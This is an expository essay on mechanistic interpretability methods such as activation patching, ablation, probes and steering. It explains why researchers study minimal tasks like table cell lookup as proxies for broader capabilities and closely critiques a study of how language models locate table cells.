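# Minimal tasks as proxies for broader capabilities in mechanistic interpretability

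## How researchers trace a behaviour inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe its goal as a complete account of what the network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace the field to the question of how a model solves a general class of problems, whereas earlier researchers mostly asked why a model had made a particular decision.

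A researcher who wants to know how a language model understands tables will usually study a much narrower task, such as finding the cell where a named row and a named column meet. This small task is a proxy, meaning that its results are expected to carry over to the broader ability. Researchers use proxies partly because they assume something about how large abilities are put together, but also in good part for technical reasons that come from how the measurements work.

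### The parts of the model

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026), a paper on teaching these techniques to non-experts, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Another model may split it differently. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream for that position.

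Two kinds of component change the residual stream, the vector a language model keeps for each token position. An attention head moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the information at a single position. Both take the current vector as input and add their result to it. Because the results add up, whatever a head in an early layer contributes stays available to every later layer, which is why Li and Subramani (2026) call the residual stream a shared communication channel in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

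After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 4 makes one token about 55 times as probable as the other (e⁴ ≈ 55). Each run of the model yields one token, so for a longer answer the software appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

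A circuit is a small subset of a model's units, together with the connections between them, that is causally responsible for some behaviour. If each attention head and MLP block counts as a unit, the models Li and Subramani studied have between 234 units (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B). Heads and blocks are convenient units because the architecture already separates them, but they may not be the natural ones. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide neatly along architectural lines, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

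### Activation patching

The standard way to find out which components matter for a behaviour is activation patching. Suppose a prompt contains a table with two rows, one listing Nike under the category "clothing" and the other listing Ikea under "furniture", and then asks for the category of Nike. This is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is the same text with "Ikea" in place of "Nike" in the question, so that the right answer changes from "clothing" to "furniture". Assume for simplicity that the two brand names take up the same number of tokens and that each answer is one token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs of the model:

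1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations, meaning the values that the components output along the way.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen component with its stored value from the clean run. All later components then compute from the altered value.

If the output of the third run moves towards "clothing", the chosen component carried information that distinguishes the Nike question from the Ikea question. The researcher repeats the third run for each of the other components until every component has a score.

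The score rests on the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "clothing" minus the logit of "furniture". To compare across prompts, researchers express the change as a share of the gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

Effect = (LD_patch − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 2.5 after the patch, the effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. The patch has closed three quarters of the gap, and "clothing" has gone from about a seventh as probable as "furniture" to about twelve times as probable. An effect of 0 means that the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Values can fall outside that range, for instance when a component makes the right answer less likely.

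The scores of different components are not shares of one total, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that a component accounts for three quarters of the behaviour. Later components receive what earlier ones have contributed, so several components in a chain can each score 0.75. In the extreme case, copying the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer always gives an effect of exactly 1, because the logits depend on nothing else, but this does not show where in the model the computation happened.

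The direction of the copying also matters. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two tests. Copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if the corrupted question changes both the row and the column, and one head carries the row while another carries the column, restoring either head alone leaves the other value wrong, so neither looks sufficient. Corrupting either head breaks the answer, which shows that both are necessary. If two heads instead carry the same information, restoring either one helps, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still supplies the clean value.

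Published descriptions do not always make the direction of patching clear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the formula above in *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, a study of how models locate table cells. Their methods section describes copying corrupted activations into the clean run, but they interpret a score near 1 as full recovery of the logit difference, which fits copying clean activations into the corrupted run.

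Patching finds only components that respond to differences between the two prompts. In the Nike and Ikea pair, both questions ask for the category, so components that deal with the column behave alike in both runs and score near zero however important they are. To find them, researchers need another pair in which the question changes from the category to, say, the price. This control over what varies is the method's main advantage, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can also mislead anyone who forgets what the pair held fixed.

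They warn that the logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours "furniture", so a patch that damages the model and flattens its predictions will lower the logit of "furniture" and raise the difference, as though the component had helped. Checking the two logits separately guards against this. They still trust the logit difference more than alternatives such as probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

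How the researcher corrupts the prompt can also change the result. Some earlier work added random noise to the vectors of the key tokens instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping in a similar word on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, and found that noise gave peak effects two to five times as high in the middle MLP blocks. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and recommend swapping words wherever possible.

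### Ablation, probes and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution and leaves the prompt unchanged. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the average over a dataset, which is a little easier to justify because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If the model then fails, the component was necessary for something, but it is harder to tell what. For example, removing a head that tracks whether the prompt is in English would also break the table lookup, though patching between two English prompts would not identify that head.

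Removing enough components does harm whichever ones are chosen, so careful researchers also remove an equal number of random components and compare the damage. Li and Subramani match the random set by component type as well. Removing an important component can also do little harm, because backup heads that are normally inactive take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the original head looked less than a third as important as it was.

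A linear probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations, such as the number of the column a token sits in. The usual measure of success is R², computed on tokens that the probe has not seen in training:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

If a probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 for tokens in columns 1, 2, 3 and 4, its squared errors sum to 0.5. The squared deviations of the true columns from their mean of 2.5 sum to 5, so R² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0.

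A high R² shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. Probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. For example, in the table study, Zhang and colleagues used probes to read the column number from the tokens inside table cells with an R² of 0.954, but patching the twenty heads that those probes had singled out had an effect of 0.025.

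Steering changes the activations, whereas probing only reads them. The researcher finds a direction that seems to represent something, adds a multiple of it to the residual stream, and observes the output. Zhang and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations at neighbouring column headers to get a vector v for "one column to the right". To shift the answer by k columns, they replaced the activation h with h + k·α·v. If the answer shifts as predicted, the direction has a causal effect on it, which a probe cannot establish. The model may still get its answer another way when it is not steered, and this is harder to rule out if the added vector is large. Zhang and colleagues set α to 8, so by their description a shift of one column added eight times the average difference between neighbours.

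### Why the task has to be small

Tracing a behaviour this way places requirements on the task, which a two-row table lookup meets almost by design. The same experiment would be harder to run on the instruction "summarise this report".

Patching requires a matched pair of prompts, which differ in one known respect and have different correct answers. Researchers can make such a pair for the lookup task by changing a brand name in the question, but it is hard to know what to change for the summary task. Altering one figure in the report may leave a good summary unchanged. Replacing the whole report changes thousands of things at once, so a successful patch would show only that the component is related to the text in some way.

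The logit difference compares two specific tokens, such as "clothing" and "furniture", so software can score thousands of answers without a human reader. A summary, however, has no single right first word, and two quite different summaries may both open with "The". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so once the clean and patched runs produce different tokens, they are no longer continuing the same text. People or another model could grade the finished summaries, but a grade is much coarser than a logit difference, which registers a partial effect even when the model's answer stays the same.

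Patching copies the value at a given layer and token position in one run to the matching position in the other, so the two prompts have to line up. If one prompt is three tokens longer, position 40 holds a different word in each. Zhang and Nanda therefore require the replacement words to have the same token length as the originals, and fall back on noise when no such words exist. Zhang and colleagues, whose tables range from 4 to 20 rows and columns, handled the varying sizes by dividing every prompt into 15 regions with fixed roles, such as "the target cell" or "the row name in the question". This works because every table prompt has the same parts, whereas two reports have no such common layout.

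The model should also get the task right most of the time. If it fails on the clean prompt, there is no correct behaviour to trace. If its logits barely differ between the two prompts, the denominator of the effect score is close to zero and the score becomes erratic. Zhang and colleagues therefore report mainly on Qwen3-4B, which answered 90 per cent of their lookups correctly, rather than the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which answered 38.8 per cent correctly. This is more a preference than a strict rule, since GPT-2 XL got only 49 per cent of the factual prompts right in Zhang and Nanda's comparison.

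The last constraint is computation, which grows with the number of components times the number of prompt pairs. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of a model that handles images as well as text, patches each of 1,152 attention heads on 200 pairs, which takes 230,400 patched runs for a first pass over the heads alone, with a one-token answer. If every token of a 200-token summary needed its own sweep, the total would be about 46 million. Patching single neurons would multiply the work again, since the models in Li and Subramani's study have between 229,376 and 350,208 of them. Faster methods estimate every component's effect at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. These methods need far less computation, but their results are less certain. The two that Li and Subramani used gave component scores that correlated only weakly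 (0.36 on average). Both methods still need a clean prompt, a corrupted one and a target token, so they speed up the sweep but don't make the summary any easier to study.

So the researcher settles for studying the lookup. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result is evidence only about how the model behaves on the kind of prompts used in the experiment. Even a full account of how a model finds Nike's category would not by itself show how it adds up a column of prices.

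## What makes a task minimal, and how one argues from it to a capability

The argument from the Nike lookup to table understanding depends on what kind of task the lookup is. The word "task" can refer to a concept or to the dataset that represents it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe a task as a human concept, such as addition, that nobody specifies formally. Researchers make the concept concrete with a dataset of inputs and correct outputs. Cell location, as a concept, means giving the value of a table cell when the question names its row and column headers. The dataset in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments has 500 tables, each with one such question. A capability is a model's ability to do a whole family of tasks, such as answering questions about tables, and people can disagree about which tasks belong to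 the family.

### Atomic tasks, minimal tasks and proxies

An atomic task is one that researchers treat as a single basic operation used in larger tasks. A task is minimal if removing any part of it would lose the operation of interest. A proxy is a task that researchers study in place of a broader capability, assuming that the findings also apply to the capability.

Whether a task is a proxy therefore depends on how a researcher uses it. Someone who runs the cell location task only to check that a new patching method works is not using it as a proxy for table understanding. In this field, "proxy" can also mean a measurable stand-in for research progress. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes an emerging shift towards evaluating work against such proxies.

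A minimal task differs from a toy model, which is a small network that researchers train in order to study it. The example that Bereska and Gavves present squeezes a list of features into a shorter vector and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the features, h is the shorter vector, W is a grid of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In their illustration, five features go into two numbers. As researchers make the features rarer, they can watch the network begin to store several of them in overlapping directions. The toy model simplifies the network, whereas cell location simplifies only the task, since Qwen3-4B is a general-purpose language model that wasn't trained for this experiment. A researcher can also simplify both by training a small network on a small task.

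A benchmark measures how well a model performs. Zhang and colleagues call their 500 samples a benchmark, and they use them as one when they report that Qwen3-4B answers 90 per cent correctly. But two models could both score 90 per cent by different methods. The researchers then patch activations to find the method, and for this purpose they need the score only to show that a working method exists.

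A minimal task isolates one operation from a real task, while an easier version of the real task can keep them all. Take the question "Which region's sales grew most between 2022 and 2023?" A simplified version might ask the same thing about three regions instead of thirty. The model would still have to work out which cells matter, find them, subtract and compare. The minimal version asks for the North's sales in 2023, so the model only has to find one cell. The simplified question is closer to what people do with tables, but anyone who used patching to study it would be tracing four operations at once.

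### How atomic is cell location?

Zhang and colleagues call cell location atomic, yet they split it into three stages: the model matches the names in the question to the table's headers, works out the position of the target cell, and passes the cell's value to the end of the prompt. They explain the second stage as counting the marks that separate columns, so that stage can be divided too.

This is consistent if "atomic" is relative to a level of description. Looking up a cell is one step in a description of what people do with tables, but several steps in a description of what happens between a model's layers. Bereska and Gavves use a stricter notion for features, which they define as units of a network's representation that do not decompose into simpler independent factors. Calling something a feature in this sense is a claim about the network that could turn out to be false, whereas calling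 a task atomic only indicates the level at which researchers stopped dividing it.

The cell location task could have been reduced further. "What is in the second row of the third column?" requires navigating the grid but not matching headers. Rai and colleagues use a task that is close to the reverse, in which the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. That requires matching a name to its partner, but there is no grid. Each of these tasks isolates roughly half of cell location.

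A task is not necessarily one operation just because a single circuit accounts for it. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition problems and box questions into one dataset and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored circuits by faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit reproduces on its own, measured from a baseline with every component ablated. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, while circuits found from each task alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions and the box circuit only 0.12 on addition, so the search had joined two largely separate mechanisms and returned them as one. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 15 per cent appeared only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit and 28 per cent in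 both. The mixed circuit's high scores alone would not have revealed that the dataset contained two tasks.

### Why the authors chose cell location

Zhang and colleagues chose cell location for two reasons. It requires both matching (linking words in the question to the table's headers) and navigation (finding where a row and a column meet when the table is written as a single line of text). It is also part of harder problems, since most questions about a table involve finding some cell.

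The tables are generated for the task, not taken from an existing dataset, so that the model can't answer from memory. Column headers come from a pool of 83 categories, no value belongs to more than one category, and the cells are filled at random. If a table assigns hobbies to people at random, for example, the model can't infer Alice's hobby from its training data. Each prompt also includes one worked example to show the expected form of the answer.

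Random values prevent a model from answering by recalling particular facts, but it can still use general knowledge. In the paper's example, the "hobby" column holds hobbies and the "score" column holds numbers, so a model that had found Alice's row could pick out her score as the only number in it, without working out any position. Navigation is therefore useful for the task but may not always be necessary.

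The paper describes cell location as a "minimal yet comprehensive proxy" for table understanding, but making a task more comprehensive means adding operations to it, which makes it less minimal. Cell location leaves out adding up a column, comparing rows, filtering by a condition, and working out which cells a question is about when it does not name them. If a researcher asked for the sum of two cells instead, the task would cover more of what people do with tables. But a patch that changed the answer might have disturbed either the lookup or the arithmetic, and the researcher would need further experiments to find out which.

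A more charitable reading is that "comprehensive" refers to the two ingredients, matching and navigation, and that cell location is the smallest task with both. This reading is coherent, but it assumes that those two ingredients make up most of table understanding. The paper's only support for that assumption is the observation that lookups are common in table problems.

### The tasks the field returns to

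Cell location is a new task, but researchers were already using small tasks with definite answers, and they have returned to a fairly short list of them. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents replicate ten well-known results to test an automated system for checking research. They call these results well-established benchmarks.

| Task | What the model has to do |
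|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" |
| Acronyms | Turn "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO" |
| Greater-than | Continue "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year |
| Gendered pronouns | Choose the pronoun that fits a person mentioned earlier |
| Copy suppression | Avoid repeating a word that has already appeared |
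| Induction | Predict "B" after "A B … A" |
| Modular addition | Give the remainder when a + b is divided by p |
| Docstrings | Fill in the argument names in the description of a function |
| Balanced brackets | Decide whether the brackets in a sequence pair up correctly |
| Maximum of a list | Give the largest of several whole numbers |

A short program could mark nearly all the answers to these tasks, and most answers are a single token. The original studies date from 2022 to 2024, and most concern GPT-2 or smaller networks. The best known is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies indirect objects. It aims to bridge the gap between detailed studies of simple behaviour in small models and broad descriptions of complicated behaviour in larger ones.

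Bai and colleagues say that each of the ten tasks has a documented ground-truth circuit, such as the one for indirect objects, which has 26 attention heads in seven functional groups. "Ground truth" here means a published finding that others accept. Sharkey and colleagues describe some test models with a stronger ground truth. Researchers make these models by compiling a known program into a network's weights, so the right explanation is certain from the start.

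Bai and colleagues also gave their agents ten open-ended questions with no established circuit. They include how a model represents sarcasm, how it maps a misspelled word to the intended one, how it recognises that a question has no answer, and whether it separates the wrongness of an act from its consequences. These questions are much closer to what people outside the field would want to know about a language model, but they are much harder to turn into matched pairs of prompts with one-token answers.

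This difference produces a selection effect. Researchers choose tasks on which their methods are likely to work, and then tend to publish their successes. Both Sharkey and colleagues and Bereska and Gavves call this streetlight interpretability, after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Suppose, for illustration, that a model does 100 things, 20 of them with compact circuits and 80 with computation spread thinly over many components. If patching gives a clear account of nine in ten of the compact cases and one in ten of the others, researchers end up with 26 clear accounts, 18 of them of compact circuits. Compact circuits then make up 69 per cent of what the field has explained, but only 20 per cent of what the model does.

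This can happen even if all 26 accounts are correct. The selection undermines the inference from the explained tasks to the unexplained ones, and a proxy depends on that inference. Sharkey and colleagues report that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well than work on hand-picked ones, as one would expect if the effect is real.

Researchers also select which cases to study within a task. Rai and colleagues kept only the tasks that each model performed with reasonable accuracy, and used only sums whose numbers and results each fit in one token. Zhang and colleagues capped their tables at 20 rows and columns, partly to keep the model's performance from collapsing. These choices are sensible, but the findings therefore describe the model where it does well, and it may process a table with 200 rows differently.

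There is still a case for reusing the same tasks. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar case for reusing the same networks, which they compare to model organisms in biology, such as the fruit fly, because many laboratories can check each other's results and build shared tools. But they also warn that a field that concentrates on toy models and selected subtasks may reward methods that fail in more realistic settings.

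### Five premises between a task and a capability

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes some failures of interpretability methods to evidence that answers a different question from the one the claim implies. This concern may apply to the table study, because its evidence is mostly about the location of single cells, while its abstract offers a "comprehensive explanation of table understanding within Transformer architectures". To get from that evidence to the broader claim, a reader has to accept five premises. Each is listed below with the conclusion that still holds if the argument stops there.

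1. The explanation is true of the task as tested. This supports the conclusion that Qwen3-4B finds cells in the stated way on prompts like the ones in the experiment. It leaves open what happens if the same table arrives with commas in place of vertical bars.
2. The explanation holds across task variants, meaning the same task with different wording, layout or size. One can then say how this model locates a named cell in general, within the range of variants that someone has tried. A request for a column total might still set off a different process.
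3. Other tasks that need the operation use the same mechanism. The lookup is then a reusable part, which the model also employs when it has to add or compare cells. How large a part of table understanding it is remains unknown.
4. The operation makes up enough of the capability. With this, the study explains a main part of how one model understands tables.
5. Other models do it the same way. Only now does the conclusion concern language models in general.

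If the explanation is wrong even for the tested prompts, all that remains is the accuracy score.

Much of the field's work goes no further than the first few items on this list. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes most current studies as ad hoc interpretations of a fixed task in a fixed model, which it says makes it hard to draw usable general lessons from them.

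Researchers need not establish the premises in order. Zhang and colleagues report that their core findings recur in five models from the Qwen and Llama families, so their result may extend to several models before anyone has shown that it extends to several kinds of table question. That would show how a number of models locate cells, but not how they handle other table questions. Researchers have no settled rules even for generalizing from one model to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes a framework for doing so and tries it on one simple type of attention head, comparing it across models of four sizes and across training runs that differ only in their random seed.

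The premise that the operation makes up enough of the capability is the hardest to test in the usual way. Bai and colleagues assess whether a finding generalises by looking at new models, new data and related tasks. Those checks can show that a mechanism is widespread, but not how much of table understanding consists of finding cells. Patching cannot settle this either, because the answer depends partly on what people mean by understanding a table. Test designers discuss this question as one of construct validity.

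Because the full conclusion needs all five premises, modest doubts about each add up. If every premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. These doubts affect narrower claims much less, because those claims need fewer premises. For example, a single model that keeps track of columns by number on one set of tables is enough to show that some language model does so, and this requires only that the explanation be true of the task as tested.

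## A worked case: how language models locate a cell in a table

Zhang and colleagues explain cell location in three stages: matching headers, locating the cell and extracting its value. Every broader claim about tables depends on whether this explanation fits the prompts they tested. The smallest tables in their study have four rows and four columns, like this invented one:

```
name | hobby | city | score
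Alice | chess | Oslo | 82
Ben | tennis | Lima | 67
Carla | piano | Cairo | 91
David | judo | Quito | 74
```

The question is "What is the score of Alice?" and the answer is 82. A person sees the scores as a column, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. The only sign in that sequence that 82 belongs under "score" is that each of them has three vertical bars before it on its line.

### The tables and the models

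The researchers chose the numbers of rows and columns at random, each between 4 and 20. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the cell exactly. The table below gives the accuracy of the five models and the layers in which the researchers place each stage.

| Model | Correct answers | Matching headers | Locating the cell | Extracting the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.8% | 1–12 | 13–18 | 19–28 |
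| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 1–16 | 17–23 | 24–36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.0% | 1–26 | 27–46 | 47–64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 1–11 | 12–14 | 15–28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 1–12 | 13–15 | 16–32 |

The baseline accuracy of Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study, varies between experiments, from 94.4 per cent before one ablation to 72.6 per cent before a test with altered tables. The paper does not explain the variation, so each result is best compared only with its own baseline.

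The paper also gives two different orders for the prompt. Its formal definition and its list of the regions used for patching put the question after the table, but its sample prompt puts the question first. The order matters because attention heads only move information forwards, so the activations in whichever part comes first cannot depend on the other part.

### Matching the question to the headers

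To study columns, the researchers changed the column name in the question but not the table. In the example, changing "score" to "hobby" would change the answer from 82 to "chess". They then patched the residual stream one layer and one region of the prompt at a time. In layers 1 to 16, patching had an effect mainly at the names in the question. Changing the row name, for example from "Alice" to "Ben", gave a similar pattern.

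High scores on those names in the first layers are unavoidable, although the paper does not mention this. The changed name is the only difference between the two prompts, so copying its vector before any layer has used it amounts to changing the name back. The fading of the scores by about layer 17 is more informative, because the relevant information from the name must have reached other positions by then.

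This reading assumes that the researchers copied clean activations into the corrupted run, but their methods section describes the reverse. Under that description, a patch that did nothing would score 1, so the description is probably wrong and the map of effects right. The ablation results do not depend on the direction of patching.

The researchers also compared vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the early layers, the vector for a name in the question was nearly always closest to that of the matching header. But the name and the header are the same word, and the vector for a word like "score" starts out identical wherever the word appears, provided that the tokenizer splits it the same way. The right header could therefore be the closest before the model had compared anything.

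Ablating the row heads gives much stronger evidence. For each attention head, the researchers measured the attention from the question's "Alice" to the table's "Alice" and subtracted the average attention to the other row names. They took the 20 heads with the largest difference, 95 per cent of which were in layers 1 to 16, and set their outputs to zero. Accuracy fell from 94.4 to 5.2 per cent. Removing 20 random heads lowered accuracy by only 13.8 percentage points, so the model depends on the selected heads far more than on a typical set.

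It is less clear that these heads match row names. When they were removed, 29.4 per cent of answers came from the right column but the wrong row, as one would expect if the model could no longer find Alice's row. When random heads were removed, the figure was 11.0 per cent. The researchers take this difference as confirmation, but removing the selected heads also caused far more errors of other kinds. If both figures are shares of all answers, wrong-row answers made up about 31 per cent of the errors without the selected heads and about 57 per cent without the random ones. Damaged models often seem to fail by picking the wrong row, so these errors are weak evidence of what the selected heads do.

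The same procedure for columns had a much smaller effect. Removing the 20 heads that most strongly linked "score" in the question to "score" in the table caused a drop of 6.6 points, less than half the drop from removing random heads. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has no comparable set of heads for column names and relies on position instead. They may be right, but backup heads could also have taken over from the removed ones. The random set might have included an unusually important head, and the paper does not say whether the researchers tried more than one set. The ablations are therefore evidence of dedicated heads for finding Alice's row, but not for finding the score column.

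Other work offers some evidence that models treat rows and columns differently. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, tested three models on lookups in tables of 256 cells. When the tables were written row by row, wrong answers tended to come from the right row but the wrong column. This makes sense for the question about Alice, because her name is on the same line as her score, while the word "score" may be hundreds of tokens away. Qwen3-4B often made the opposite error with random heads removed. Both findings can be true, because an ablated model may fail in ways that an intact one does not.

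### Counting the bars

The study's central claim is that the model keeps a running count of columns. The first evidence comes from linear probes trained to predict row and column positions from the tokens inside cells. The probes did best at layer 17, with an R² of 0.954 for columns and 0.809 for rows.

The predicted column number rises across each line of the table and drops back to zero at the line break. For "Alice | chess | Oslo | 82" it would go 0, 1, 2, 3, and then return to 0 at "Ben". The predicted row number stays the same along a line and goes up by one at the next. Both predictions become less accurate at higher row and column numbers, which fits the idea that the model handles large tables less well.

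Zhang and colleagues infer from the gap between 0.954 and 0.809 that columns are the model's main means of navigation. An appendix to their paper suggests another explanation, which they do not discuss. The probes did not predict plain row and column numbers. They predicted a position between 0 and 1, obtained by dividing the number by the largest one in that table:

z = index / (total − 1)

The header line shows how many columns a table has, but not how many rows are still to come. If rows are numbered from zero, the third row has z = 2/3 in a table of four rows but 2/19, or about 0.11, in a table of twenty. A model that counted rows perfectly but could not look ahead would reach an R² of only about 0.74 on tables of these sizes. Scores should therefore be lower for rows than for columns, whichever dimension the model relies on.

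The reported 0.809 is above that limit. This may be because the researchers seem to have split individual tokens, rather than whole tables, between training and testing. Tokens from the same table could then appear in both sets, and a probe could learn to recognise the table and memorise its length. Memorised lengths would not explain the sawtooth pattern as easily, because a count that restarts on every line does not depend on the table's length.

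The bars seem to encode the count before the cells do. Probes trained on the bars passed an R² of 0.95 in the early layers, while probes on cell contents became accurate only after about layer 15. The other four models showed the same delay. It also appeared when the tables were written with commas or in HTML, where a closing tag ends each cell. The researchers used only probes on these formats, so the result shows that the count is present, but not that the model uses it.

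*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model counts characters in a line of text, independently supports the idea that separators carry position. Its appendix describes features that respond to separators in particular rows or columns of Markdown tables. On larger tables, the representations of row and column numbers resembled the ones the model uses to count characters.

To test whether the count matters, Zhang and colleagues swapped rows or columns of the table and kept the question the same. They then patched two sets of 20 heads, which they had chosen by how well probes could read positions at the bars or inside the cells:

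| How the heads were chosen | Effect for columns | Effect for rows |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on the bars | 0.958 | 0.527 |
| Probes on the cells | 0.025 | 0.006 |

They conclude that the coordinates originate at the bars, but the experiment they describe does not quite support this. They chose the first set of heads by looking at the bars but patched both sets at the target cell. The scores show that some heads bring information to the cell, that this information affects the answer, and that the probes on the cells picked out the wrong heads. To show that the information comes from the bars, they would have had to change the activations at the bars. They also report no comparison with random heads.

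The paper also does not say whether the headers were swapped along with the cells. If the whole "score" column changes places with the "city" column, header included, Alice's score is still 82, so the logit difference should hardly change and the denominator of the effect score would be close to zero. If only the cells move and the headers stay, the right answer changes. The scores make more sense on this second reading.

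The most direct evidence for counting is much simpler. The researchers inserted extra bars into the target row and measured how often the model still gave the original answer. They compared this with inserting random characters of the same token length:

| What they inserted | Before the target column | After the target column |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bars | 26.2% | 68.8% |
| Random characters | 66.5% | 68.0% |

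Baseline accuracy was 72.6 per cent. Only extra bars before the target lowered it substantially, as a counting mechanism predicts. Added length made little difference, and neither did extra bars after the target, which don't change the target's place in the count. This result does not depend on the patching or the probes.

The researchers could have made a sharper test with the same data by checking which wrong answers the model gave. In "Alice | | chess | Oslo | 82", the fourth position now holds "Oslo". A model that counts bars should answer "Oslo", whereas a model that simply fails on malformed rows could give any wrong answer. The paper reports only accuracy, so it does not show whether the wrong answers were off by the expected number of columns.

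### From a column number to a cell

The model still has to use the count to find 82. Zhang and colleagues report that the effect of patching moves from the names in the question to the target cell in layers 17 to 23. They interpret this shift as the point at which the model locates the cell.

This finding conflicts with the layout in the paper's formal definition. If the table comes before the question, the activations at 82 are the same whether the question asks for Alice's score or her hobby, so copying them from one run to the other has no effect. A positive effect is possible only if the question comes first. But then the question's "Alice" could not attend to the table's "Alice", and the researchers used that attention to choose the row heads. Both results can be right only if the two experiments used different layouts or the paper misdescribes one of them.

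The Llama models add to the doubt, because their effect scores at the table's tokens were close to zero throughout. The paper suggests that these models store less information in the table and retrieve the value directly from the final position. That may be true, but any model would score zero there if the prompt put the table first. The path information takes through the target cell is therefore uncertain, though the results from the ablation of row heads and the test with extra bars still hold.

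The paper's other evidence for this stage concerns how attention heads compare positions. A head forms a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at each position it could draw from. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head attends to that key's position. These models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each vector by an angle that depends on its position in the text, so the dot product reflects the distance between the two positions.

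Zhang and colleagues averaged the query vectors for questions about column j, and the key vectors for cells in column l. They then inserted the column numbers as if they were positions in the text:

S(j, l) = RoPE(q̄ⱼ, j)ᵀ RoPE(k̄ₗ, l)

They selected the 20 heads with the highest S for matching columns relative to other columns. A chart of S for these heads shows a bright diagonal where j equals l. They call this strong evidence that the model navigates by column number.

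This evidence is much weaker than it looks, for two reasons that the paper does not consider. The researchers chose the heads for having a diagonal, so the chart was bound to show one. Rotary encoding also favours a diagonal by itself. Take the simplest case, in which the query and the key are both the vector (1, 0) for every column and therefore contain no information about columns. Rotating them by jθ and lθ gives

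S(j, l) = cos((j − l)θ)

If θ is 0.5 radians, S is 1 for matching columns, 0.88 for neighbours and 0.54 for columns two apart. The diagonal comes entirely from the inserted numbers. In a real prompt, the model rotates by token position, and the question may be hundreds of tokens away from the cell.

The published values for Qwen3-0.6B show signs of this. For a question about column 2, S is 8.6 at column 2, falls to 1.2 at column 6, and climbs back to 7.2 at column 13. For column 3 the second peak is at column 14, and for column 4 it is at column 15. In all three cases the second peak is eleven columns away. One would expect this regular spacing from rotation, since cosines repeat, but it would be odd in a mechanism that picks out one column.

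In Qwen3-4B, 90 per cent of the selected heads lie in layers 17 to 23, which is somewhat informative because the selection did not require it. Inserting the same number for every column would show how much of the diagonal comes from the model, because any remaining preference for matching columns would have to come from the vectors themselves.

In the Llama models, all the values of S are negative for single-cell questions, and the authors suggest that these heads suppress the wrong columns. The negative sign alone does not show this, because attention depends on differences between scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, a question about column 2 scores −3.1 at column 2, −3.6 at column 3 and −4.8 at column 19, so the matching column still gets the most attention of the three.

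### Moving the answer to another column

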